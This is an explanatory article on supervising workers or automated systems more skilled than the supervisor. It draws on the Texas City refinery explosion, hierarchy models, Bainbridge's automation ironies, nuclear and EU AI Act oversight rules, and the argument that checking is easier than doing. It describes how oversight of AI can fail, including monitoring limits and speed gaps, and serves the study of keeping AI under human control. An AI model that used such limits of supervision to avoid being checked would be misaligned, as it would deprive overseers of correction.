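# Skill gaps between supervisors and the workers or automated systems they oversee

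## What a supervisor does and which skills it takes

Supervision means watching another's work and being able to correct it. The worker may be a person, such as a junior engineer, or a machine, such as a refinery's control system or a program that writes software. In many trades the supervisor once did the same job well, which is partly why people trust the supervision. The skill gap is the difference in relevant skill between supervisor and worker. It is positive when the supervisor is more skilled and reversed when the worker is. Company directors have long supervised specialists whose work they could not do, and automated systems that work faster than people and handle more data have made such reversed gaps more common. Whether supervision still works across a reversed gap is an open question in engineering, management and artificial intelligence (AI) research.

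### An engineer and a plant operator

A familiar example of supervision is a senior engineer reviewing a junior's design. In the United States, a licensed engineer may seal plans prepared by someone else only after supervising the work closely enough to be in "responsible charge" of it. *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* (Tripp, 2024) describes what North Carolina has required since May 2024. The engineer must have the authority to change, reject or approve the work, both in progress and at the end, and must use it. The engineer must also know the job's scope and special requirements, answer questions about design decisions in enough detail to show proficiency, and accept full responsibility, with records to prove it. The state's licensing board still recommends a ten-question test by a former member, Stacey Smith. Some of her questions concern the junior more than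 the design, such as whether the supervisor trained this person and knows his or her methods. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, excludes engineers who only review documents after others have prepared them.

The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes the restart of a unit at BP's Texas City refinery on March 23, 2005. The unit included a 170-foot tower for separating lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. The operator sat in a control room and could monitor the tower only through its instruments. The level instrument covered a five-foot span near the bottom. The startup procedure called for an outlet valve to regulate the level automatically, but the operator believed he had instructions to hold the liquid back, so he closed the valve. For about three hours the crew pumped liquid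 in and almost none came out. The level reading fell from 97 to 79 percent, which he thought was normal because in his experience the level dropped as the tower warmed. At 1:04 p.m. his screen showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet. Ten minutes later the tower overflowed, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180.

### The steps of the job

Both supervisors have to know what correct work looks like, notice a departure from it, find the cause, decide what to do, and intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same loop for AI systems, in which the supervisor monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. In its worked example, a radiologist spots an error in the output of a program that reads scans, judges that it puts the patient at risk, decides to override it and changes the report. *Automation*,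 an overview by the MIT researcher Sheridan, also covers planning and programming before the work and learning after it. Planning and programming matter for skill because a supervisor who wrote the specification already knows a good deal about what correct work looks like. Smith's test for engineers includes a related question on whether the supervisor obtained or set the criteria.

At Texas City nearly every step went wrong. The written procedure called for a level reading of 50 percent, but crews routinely ran higher, so their idea of a normal startup already differed from the official one. One high-level alarm went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on throughout, and nobody noticed that a second, independent alarm never sounded. The pressure jumped at 12:41 p.m. because rising liquid was squeezing the gas above it. The crew blamed overheating at the bottom of the tower, which they had come to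 expect from earlier startups, and vented the gas. The operator then rightly began to open the outlet valve, but he didn't know that the tower was overfilling. By the time the outflow matched the inflow, the liquid was expanding from the heat, so it kept rising.

The operator could act, and eventually did, but he lacked an accurate picture of what was happening. Gaube and colleagues split monitoring into three requirements: the relevant information must be available, and the supervisor must detect it and interpret it correctly. The screen did not show the true level. The pressure was available, but the crew misread it. Greater skill might well have corrected the misreading. It could have made up for the missing level only indirectly, by making someone suspicious of the instrument, which operations staff had reported as inaccurate before the startup.

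### Supervision, control and oversight

Writers on AI often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them and uses "supervision" for both. Control prevents failures before or during the work, through technical design or day-to-day operation. Oversight detects failures and has them corrected, often after the fact or at the level of management and policy. An outlet valve that regulates the liquid level in a tower is control, and so is a senior engineer's correction to a half-finished calculation. A licensing board that later examines the engineer's records exercises oversight.

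Whether an arrangement is control or oversight depends partly on where one draws the edges of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects bad products. The arrangement is control if the inspector is considered part of the line, and oversight if the inspector is considered separate. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight meant to prevent harm needs some form of control to act through, and that all oversight needs the ability to detect failures. In their account, a reviewer may miss a mistake through ordinary error, in which case a further review helps. A reviewer may also lack the understanding to see that type of failure at all, and then adding reviewers with the same gap helps little.

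The term "human oversight", used in the European Union's AI Act, has a looser meaning. It usually covers stopping or overriding a system while it runs, which involves control as Manheim and Homewood define it.

### Four conditions, and where skill enters

In the summer of 2025 a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, brought together specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law to work out what makes human oversight of AI effective. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report four conditions. The definitions come from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*:

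- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.
- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A stop button that doesn't work confers none.
- Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Someone watching a fleet of driverless cars on an uneventful night may lose it through boredom.
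- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role, above all a willingness to reduce the risk.

Skill mainly affects epistemic access. When Sterz and colleagues list what helps or hinders each condition, they link expertise in the task to epistemic access and sometimes to causal power, but not to self-control or intentions. An expert who has not slept, or who stands to lose by halting production, can still fail on those two. Training in how to supervise, by contrast, could help with all four conditions. The definition leaves out competence because it overlaps with the other conditions, though Sterz and colleagues doubt that an incompetent person could be effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly links epistemic access to mastery of the work.

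Epistemic access is a threshold that a supervisor meets by knowing enough to reduce the risk, and Sterz and colleagues say this knowledge need not be perfect. North Carolina sets a higher threshold, "full professional knowledge" of the work. Neither standard depends on how the supervisor compares with the worker or system being supervised, so a positive skill gap is not one of the conditions. The dispute is over whether a person can know enough about a piece of work without being at least as good at it as the worker or system that did it.

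### What the gap can be a gap in

"More skilled" can mean knowing more about the task, working faster, handling more information, or knowing more about a particular system and its current state. A supervisor can easily be ahead of a worker in one of these and behind in another. One of the two day-shift supervisors at Texas City had 20 years' experience of the unit and probably knew the task better than most of the people he supervised. But he arrived more than an hour late and took no handover from the night crew, who had already filled the tower past the top of the instrument's range. The board operator had read the one-line log entry and spoken to a colleague from the night shift, and so started out knowing more than the supervisor about the state of the tower that morning. The supervisor left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency. The other supervisor, who had very little experience of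 the unit, was busy with another unit and took no part in the startup.

The control system handled more readings than any operator could, and faster, but its figure for the level was wrong by 150 feet. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes similar problems in the 1994 explosion at a Welsh refinery. The control system there showed a valve as open when it was shut, and an excess of alarms made the operators' response less effective. In both cases, the operators still had to judge whether the system was showing the true state of the plant.

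Different gaps need different remedies. A supervisor who doesn't know the current state of the work needs better instruments or a proper handover, and more experience would not help. A gap in speed can rule out live intervention even where people understand the machine completely. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise in real time, so engineers set its limits beforehand. A gap in knowledge of the task is harder to close, and most of the argument concerns that gap.

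Knowledge of the task includes both the ability to do the work oneself and the separate ability to tell good work from bad. NSPE's *Licensure* quotes a case in which the engineering society's ethics board found nothing improper in an unregistered engineer checking a registered engineer's design, provided that a registered engineer made the final decisions. The board assumed that the checker was qualified to do the checking. It evidently thought that someone could be fit to check a design without being entitled to sign it. However, a licence is only a rough proxy for skill, and the ruling concerned ethics rather than whether such checks catch errors.

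At 10:10 a.m. at the Texas City refinery, the instruments showed liquid entering the tower at 20,000 barrels a day and leaving through the outlet valve at 4,100, and the second figure was false. Yet the level reading fell over the next three hours. Noticing that these readings conflict takes arithmetic more than skill at running a refinery. But thinking to compare them, and knowing whether much liquid could be leaving by another route, takes some knowledge of the plant. It is disputed how separate the skills of checking and operating are in practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models the ability to verify as something that needs upkeep.

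### Capacity and demand

Supervision also takes more than skill. A senior engineer can read everything one junior writes but not everything forty write, even if the skill gap is the same. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a study of how companies might track the automation of AI research, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) distinguish oversight capacity from oversight demand. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve oversight. It includes understanding of the process, which depends partly on expertise, and resources such as staff and monitoring tools. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs, and it rises with the volume of work, the error rate and the stakes. Chan and colleagues are ultimately concerned with the oversight gap, the difference between the demand and the oversight that people actually carry out.

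That last phrase is there because cost or negligence can leave capacity unused. BP had spare capacity at Texas City, in a sense, because two experienced technicians who normally covered the unit were on site, but managers had assigned them elsewhere. BP's own safety procedures required experienced supervision of the startup, but there was none after 10:47 a.m.

Automation can raise or lower both the demand for oversight and the capacity to provide it. AI systems that make fewer errors than people reduce demand, while systems that produce more code and experiments per day increase it. Chan and colleagues expect detailed logs and automated monitoring to increase capacity, but expect it to fall if researchers lose the close knowledge of a codebase that comes from working on it by hand.

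### Five positions and three questions

There are five main views on how much the skill gap matters.

1. A supervisor must be more skilled than the worker, because only someone who could do the job will recognise an unusual failure and know how to put it right, a view that Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* applied to the operators of automated plants.
2. Checking work takes less skill than doing it, so the less able party can supervise the more able one.
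3. Authority and incentives matter more than skill, since a supervisor who cannot stop the work, or who suffers for stopping it, will fail however much he or she knows.
4. Machines can make up the skill that a supervisor lacks, by helping people judge work that they could not judge unaided.
5. Developers and operators should limit automated systems to what people can follow, and accept some loss of speed or capability as the price.

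Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact. Does a reviewer less skilled than the worker improve the results or make them worse? What happens to review when work arrives faster than people can take it in? Do supervisors keep their skill once a machine does the work they learned it from?

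## The case that a supervisor must be more skilled than the worker

People who think a supervisor must be more skilled than the worker tend to be thinking of either a worker who gets stuck and needs someone who knows the answer, or a machine that normally runs by itself but goes wrong, so that someone has to take over. Economists have modelled the first case in some detail. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the second in 1983, and engineers still cite her account.

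### Answering the questions that workers cannot

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, argued that when it is hard to match a problem with someone who can solve it, most of a firm's staff should learn only the common problems, while a few specialise in the rare ones and help the others. Economists call this management by exception. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, give the example of a call centre, where an agent who can't help a caller passes the call to a more experienced manager. Teaching every agent to solve the rare problems would be mostly wasted effort, because each agent would seldom meet one. Hard calls can't go straight to the manager, because nobody can tell which calls are hard until someone has tried to deal with them.

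Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge*, reduce the model to two layers, and it then takes only a few lines of algebra. Each worker meets one problem per period and can solve a share z of all problems. The worker passes the remaining share, 1 − z, to a supervisor, who spends a fraction h of the period on each one whether or not she finds the answer. A team of n workers therefore takes up hn(1 − z) of her time. She has one period to give, so the largest team she can serve is

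n = 1/(h(1 − z)).

If the supervisor can solve a share s of all problems, including every problem the workers can solve, the team solves a share s of the n problems it meets, so it produces n × s.

Suppose that workers can solve 80 percent of problems, the supervisor can solve 95 percent, and each referral takes a tenth of her period. She can then supervise n = 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50 workers, and the team solves 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 problems. If all 51 people worked alone, they would solve 50 × 0.8 + 0.95 = 40.95, so having a supervisor raises output by 16 percent. She can solve 15 of every 20 problems that the workers cannot, so she solves 7.5 of the ten referred to her each period, compared with the 0.95 she would solve working alone.

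If the workers can solve 95 percent too, referrals become so rare that one supervisor could serve 200 workers, but she cannot solve any of the ten problems they bring her. The team produces 190, while 201 people working alone would produce 190.95, so the firm loses the 0.95 she would have produced herself. A supervisor who knew less than the workers would also add nothing in this model.

The gap can be small, though. In the model, a supervisor is worth having whenever the share of referrals she can solve is greater than h × s, which is 9.5 percent in this example. Workers who solve 94 percent of problems still gain from a supervisor who solves 95 percent, because she can answer one in six of their questions. If each referral took 80 percent of her period, however, even the original gap of 15 percentage points would be too small to justify a supervisor. When questions take little time to answer,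 the model supports requiring a supervisor to know something the workers don't, but not requiring her to be far ahead of them.

Some evidence suggests that firms do organise themselves this way. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) cites a study of US law firms in which Garicano and Hubbard found that more knowledgeable managers work with more knowledgeable subordinates and lead larger teams, as the model predicts. This is evidence of how firms use a skill gap, but little evidence of how they would fare without one.

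### Workers who do not know they are stuck

In this model, a worker who cannot solve a problem knows it and says so, though Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg note that she cannot tell what kind of problem it is or who could solve it. No worker mistakes a wrong answer for a right one or hides a failure. The supervisor answers questions and never inspects finished work. The model therefore does not cover cases like Texas City, where the operator thought the falling level reading was normal and so had no reason to ask for help.

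Suppose the workers in the first example fail to notice half of their failures. They refer only 10 percent of problems, so one supervisor can serve 100 of them and the team appears more efficient, but one piece of work in ten is wrong and nobody knows which. To find the bad work, the supervisor has to look at all of it. If looking at one piece takes her as long as answering a question did, she can serve only 10 workers instead of the original 50. Her team then produces 9.5, against 8.95 for 11 people working alone, so the gain falls from 16 percent to about 6. Even this assumes that she recognises every error she would not have made herself. The whole gain depends on her skill at checking, which the original model did not include.

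The versions of the model above assume that a more knowledgeable person knows everything a less knowledgeable one does. That fits a trade in which people rise through the ranks, but Garicano's original model, published in 2000, does not depend on the assumption. It starts with people of equal ability who choose what to learn, and it implies that the layers of an efficient firm should have no knowledge in common. A supervisor who learned the routine problems would be wasting effort, because the workers solve those problems before they reach her. The efficient supervisor in this version therefore cannot do the workers' job. She would be good at answering their questions but bad at checking their routine work. This version does not support the view that a manager should first have done the job.

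The assumption matters more when machines are involved. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) puts AI systems into a hierarchy where everyone's knowledge can be ranked on one scale. If the systems know about as much as ordinary workers, the most knowledgeable people move to supporting the AI's routine work. If the systems know as much as the people who used to answer questions, the least knowledgeable people take their questions to the AI instead, while the most knowledgeable still use AI for routine work and handle what it can't solve. If an AI knew more than everyone, nobody could solve the problems it couldn't, so the model would give no economic reason to put a person above it. One might still want a person there for other reasons, such as having someone to hold responsible.

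Ide and Talamàs drop the single scale in a later paper, *The Turing Valley* (2024). They assume that each problem is difficult in two ways, and that the machine is better than people at handling one kind of difficulty and worse at the other. Suppose the two kinds are independent, and the machine can cope with 90 percent of cases on the first and 50 percent on the second, while the human can cope with 50 percent on the first and 90 percent on the second. Alone, each solves 45 percent of problems, so neither is more skilled overall. If the machine tries first and the human then starts afresh on whatever it could not solve, the human's contribution raises the total to 65 percent. If they can also combine partial solutions, they solve 81 percent.

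This weakens the original claim a good deal, because the supervisor now has to be better only at something the work requires, rather than at the work as a whole. Ide and Talamàs still assume that the machine detects when it has failed.

### Bainbridge's operator

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) mainly discusses process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator mostly watches the automatic system and, if something looks wrong, either calls a more experienced operator or takes over.

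Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that this skill fades without practice, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a novice again. He then has trouble telling whether a swing in the readings comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. He also takes over only when something is already wrong, which probably calls for unusual actions. She concluded that he needs to be more skilled and less busy than average when he takes over, even though his job has weakened his skills and the emergency has given him more to do.

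The operator also has to work out what has gone wrong. This requires knowing how the process behaves well enough to devise a response to a situation nobody planned for. In Bainbridge's view, people acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Students remember little of what they are taught in a classroom without practice, because they have nothing to connect it to. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly lacks this knowledge and must act on very little information.

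Calling a more experienced colleague does not solve the problem unless he has stayed in practice. This makes management by exception harder to apply to automatic systems. Garicano's supervisor handles a steady stream of hard problems, ten per period in the example above, which presumably keeps her in practice, but a good automatic system produces hardly any.

Bainbridge thought that an unskilled person could not even do the watching. She cited laboratory work showing that people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so the plant needs alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to force them to look, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate her point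 in terms of skill, saying that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking for and would be useless if they had to take over.

Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in the reason for automating. The company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check that it was doing the job properly. In a complicated process, such as a batch whose readings should follow a set path over time, the operator needs special training or a special display to know what the right path is. Checking is harder still when a computer makes the decisions. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more accurately, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge in a general way whether its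 decisions are acceptable. She called this "an impossible task" because the operator's disagreement is poor evidence that the computer is wrong if the company brought it in to replace human judgement that was not good enough.

Most of her remedies are meant to keep the operator skilled. He could run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or, if managers reject that idea, practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted the training to teach general strategies, not set responses to particular faults. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on training.

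Bainbridge's paper is five pages long and rests more on reasoning than on data. Some of its support is anecdotal, such as the account of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching it to manual. But later accidents fit parts of the argument. Hollnagel and Dekker discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training to fly it. The new aircraft had software that could push the nose down, and nobody had told the pilots it existed. These trained airline pilots did not obviously lack general flying skill, but they lacked a particular piece of knowledge about the aircraft that someone could have given them.

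### Licences and competence clauses

Regulators have written versions of this argument into law, most clearly in nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a rule in July 1983 requiring every plant to have a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators on shift at all times. The staff guidance in the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* gives this history. Candidates for a licence take a written exam and an operating test, and the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) also covers the inspection of requalification programmes. A senior operator's licence allows its holder both to handle the controls and to direct the operators who handle them, so the person in charge must have shown that he or she can do the job.

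After the accident the NRC also required a shift technical advisor, who gives the crew engineering advice when the plant behaves abnormally. The training rule on FindLaw, a legal reference site, lists both shift supervisors and shift technical advisors among the staff whom a plant must train and qualify. An advisor may understand the reactor's physics better than the operators do but be worse at running it, so the job doesn't fit the simple picture of a more skilled person above a less skilled one. Bainbridge wanted one operator to have both kinds of skill, and the NRC in effect split them between two people.

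Newer rules make the split more flexible. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes Part 53, an optional set of rules that took effect on April 29, 2026. The NRC's guidance for Part 53 covers plants that use other engineering expertise in place of a dedicated adviser. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the plant's staffing plan must describe how the crew will get that expertise, in all plant conditions, if they meet a situation "not covered by procedures or training". This expertise has nearly the same role that Garicano gave the supervisor. By requiring it, the NRC also accepts Bainbridge's point that procedures cannot cover everything.

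Part 53 also relaxes the operator licensing requirement for some plants. eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* puts a plant in a "self-reliant-mitigation" class if its design meets the safety criteria without anyone having to act during an accident. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that "generally licensed" operators at these plants replace the individually licensed operators required by the older rules. The NRC evidently ties individual licensing to whether safety could depend on what a person does. If no one has to act during an accident, much of Bainbridge's case for a highly skilled operator no longer applies, provided that the designers have anticipated the accidents that matter.

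The European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of work and sets a vaguer standard. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, two people must generally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

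These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives a date of August 2, 2028. Organisations already have a more general duty to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with these systems.

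The nuclear rules and the AI Act require different levels of competence. A senior reactor operator must be able to do the job of the people they direct. Someone overseeing an AI system that reads medical scans needs "necessary" competence, but the Act does not explicitly require them to read scans as well as the system does. It could hardly do so for systems that outperform every available person. Both standards are thresholds, like the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues describe, and neither regulator measures the supervisor against the machine. These rules show that regulators believe competence matters, but they are not evidence of how much a supervisor needs.

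### Which steps need skill at the task

Bainbridge's case is strongest when the supervisor has to take over from the machine. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects must be able to fly the aircraft, and skill at judging other people's flying will not be enough. But when she wrote that the operator should be more skilled than average, she was comparing him with other operators. He needs to be better than the automatic system only in situations it can't handle, much like the human in *The Turing Valley* who is better at one kind of difficulty. An autopilot may hold altitude more precisely than any pilot, for example, but the pilot can still fly better once a sensor has failed.

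Even that need depends on whether anyone has to take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. But an aircraft can't be shut down in flight, and some chemical processes are dangerous or very expensive to stop. She thought only an automatic response could handle a failure that develops within seconds, however skilled the operator. Takeover skill therefore matters most in processes that must keep running and that leave a person enough time to act.

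Diagnosis is harder to classify because Bainbridge's discussion of training suggests that it involves two abilities. She reported that simple pictures of a control panel could train people to detect some faults, if the faults showed up in the panel's steady state. That is skill at checking, and people can acquire it without running the plant. This training did not prepare them for unknown faults or for choosing a corrective action. Those require an understanding of how the process responds to changes, and an obvious way to get it is to control the process or a good simulation of it. So a supervisor who only has to notice a familiar fault and raise the alarm needs less skill than one who has to explain a new fault and repair it.

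Answering a worker's question takes knowledge that the worker lacks, but one supervisor need not have all of it. A ward manager who cannot interpret an unusual heart trace can call a cardiologist. She needs to know that the trace is unusual, that it might be urgent, and whom to call. In Garicano's hierarchies, a supervisor can pass a problem further up. Requiring someone in the organisation to know more than the worker is much easier to defend than requiring the immediate supervisor to. Even the weaker requirement cannot be met if the worker is a machine that knows more than anyone the organisation can call.

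Bainbridge's argument about real-time checking concerns speed, as with a car's fuel injection, so it does not support the claim that a supervisor must be more skilled than the worker. Greater skill does not help an operator follow a thousand decisions per second. Her argument also covers only checking while the plant runs, so it does not rule out having engineers examine the program's records afterwards.

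The remaining claim is that a person with inadequate judgement cannot decide which of the computer's decisions to accept. This assumes that judging a decision takes the same ability as making it, which is often false. A plant manager who cannot choose the best temperatures for a batch of resin can still send a sample to the laboratory and reject the batch if it fails. He judges the computer by its results, so he does not have to judge the temperatures himself. This is easy with resin because the test is quick and a bad batch costs little. But an engineer who approves the size of a dam's spillway, the channel that carries floodwater safely past the dam, has to judge the calculation itself, because the flood that would test it may not come for a century. If a program made that calculation because no engineer could do it well enough, then, unless there is some other way to check it, the engineer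 is in the position that Bainbridge described.

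## The case that checking work takes less skill than doing it

An engineer who could not calculate the size of a dam's spillway may still be able to check the calculation, if it is presented in a form that makes errors easy to find. People who think that checking takes less skill than doing expect this to be true of much other work. If they are right, a supervisor can oversee a worker or machine that is better at the job than the supervisor is.

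### Evaluation and generation

The claim has been most influential in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, called it "a very general principle" that evaluation is easier than generation. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to do most of that research while people judged the results. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he limited the claim to "a lot of tasks that we care about". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued much the same. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, interprets Christiano as holding the stronger view that checking a solution is generally easy, not just easier than finding it.

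Leike's examples come mostly from ordinary life. Football fans can tell which team is winning, though hardly any of them could play at that level. Shoppers compare smartphones they could not build. Employers judge their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. His research example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where he estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees made the same decision on 77 percent of papers.

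That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would already agree on 62.5 percent of them. The reviewers also write such papers themselves, so the example shows that checking takes less time than doing, but not that it takes less skill. A supervisor who knows less than the worker needs checking to take less skill. The football fan is a better example of this, but the fan has a scoreboard and a simple rule for who wins.

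Leike also listed cases where checking is harder than doing. Writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need laboratory equipment to find out what is in them, so poor products flood the market.

### Sudoku and the class NP

The mathematical support for the claim starts with puzzles like sudoku, which Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives as an example of work that is easier to check than to do. A sudoku grid has 81 cells, and the solver must fill it so that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. A child who knows no solving techniques can check a finished grid by comparing it with the printed clues and looking over the 27 groups of nine digits. A puzzle with 30 clues leaves 51 blank cells, and there are 9⁵¹ ways to fill them, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸.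 Good solvers rule out nearly all of these quickly, and a computer solves an ordinary puzzle in a fraction of a second. But as grids get larger, the work of checking grows roughly in line with the number of cells, while the worst-case time of every known solving method grows explosively. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a similar example. Multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers takes a split second, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible.

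In computer science, a yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" case has a certificate that a fixed procedure can check in polynomial time, and no certificate passes in a "no" case. Polynomial time means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. For the question "does this grid puzzle have a solution?", the certificate is the completed grid. The class P contains the problems that can be solved in polynomial time without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, and most computer scientists think that NP contains more, but nobody has proved it. One informal version of the question, from Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies*, is whether trying every possibility is sometimes essentially the best one can do.

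Even a proof that P and NP differ would give only limited support to the claim about supervision. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. The proof would show that some of them are hard to solve, but not how much supervised work is easy to check.

The definition of NP guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers. A completed grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows whether every unsolvable puzzle has a short proof that it is unsolvable. Similarly, a programmer can show a reviewer a bug, but a claim that there are no bugs covers every possible input.

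### How far finding is from checking

P versus NP is the question of whether finding a solution is ever much harder than checking one. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a guess about how much harder it is for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "this or that or the other". Checking a proposed choice takes one pass through the list, while trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explains that under the hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, any algorithm for 3-SAT would need at least 2^(cn) time, for some constant c greater than zero.

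In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic published its own proof soon afterwards. A month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler one. Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 for 65,536 variables and is still 1/2 for 2²⁵⁶ variables, which is about 10⁷⁷.

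The result narrows the presumed gap between finding a solution and checking one but doesn't close it. The running time is still far above polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. The result also makes no practical difference to anyone solving such problems today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers every input that could fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other well-known problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

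### Questioning someone who knows more

A certificate is a single message from the person who found the answer. A checker who can ask questions can learn much more. Suppose a wine merchant says that two wines are different, but they taste the same to a restaurant owner. The owner tosses a coin to choose one, pours it where the merchant can't see, and asks him which it is. If the wines are identical, the merchant has to guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the owner can be almost sure that the wines differ, although he still can't taste the difference.

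In an interactive proof, a weak verifier puts random questions to a powerful prover, who may be lying, and a false claim has only a tiny chance of surviving. For example, a prover can convince a verifier that two large network diagrams show different networks, rather than the same network with different labels. The verifier secretly picks one diagram at random, shuffles its labels and asks which one it was, which the prover can only guess if the networks are the same. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These include every problem in NP and also proving that an NP problem has no solution, so a prover with enough computing power could convince a much weaker verifier that a huge sudoku can't be solved.

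This is the best theoretical support for supervising across a reversed gap, and it partly inspired proposals for debates between AI systems. But it requires a precisely defined question. The merchant's answers show only that the wines differ, not which one the owner should buy.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics in 2026 is a good practical test because AI systems are now producing proofs that nobody had managed to find. Many are written in Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes as a programming language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Suppose a proof uses the fact that any number divisible by 6 is divisible by 3. To apply this to a particular number, the code must supply a proof that the number is divisible by 6, and Lean confirms that the proof fits. A small program called the kernel checks every step this way, without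 using the reason for the step or searching for the next one. The mathematics may be far more advanced than a sudoku, but the checking is just as mechanical. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has 2.5 million lines of code, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one checker can check all of it in about 100 seconds.

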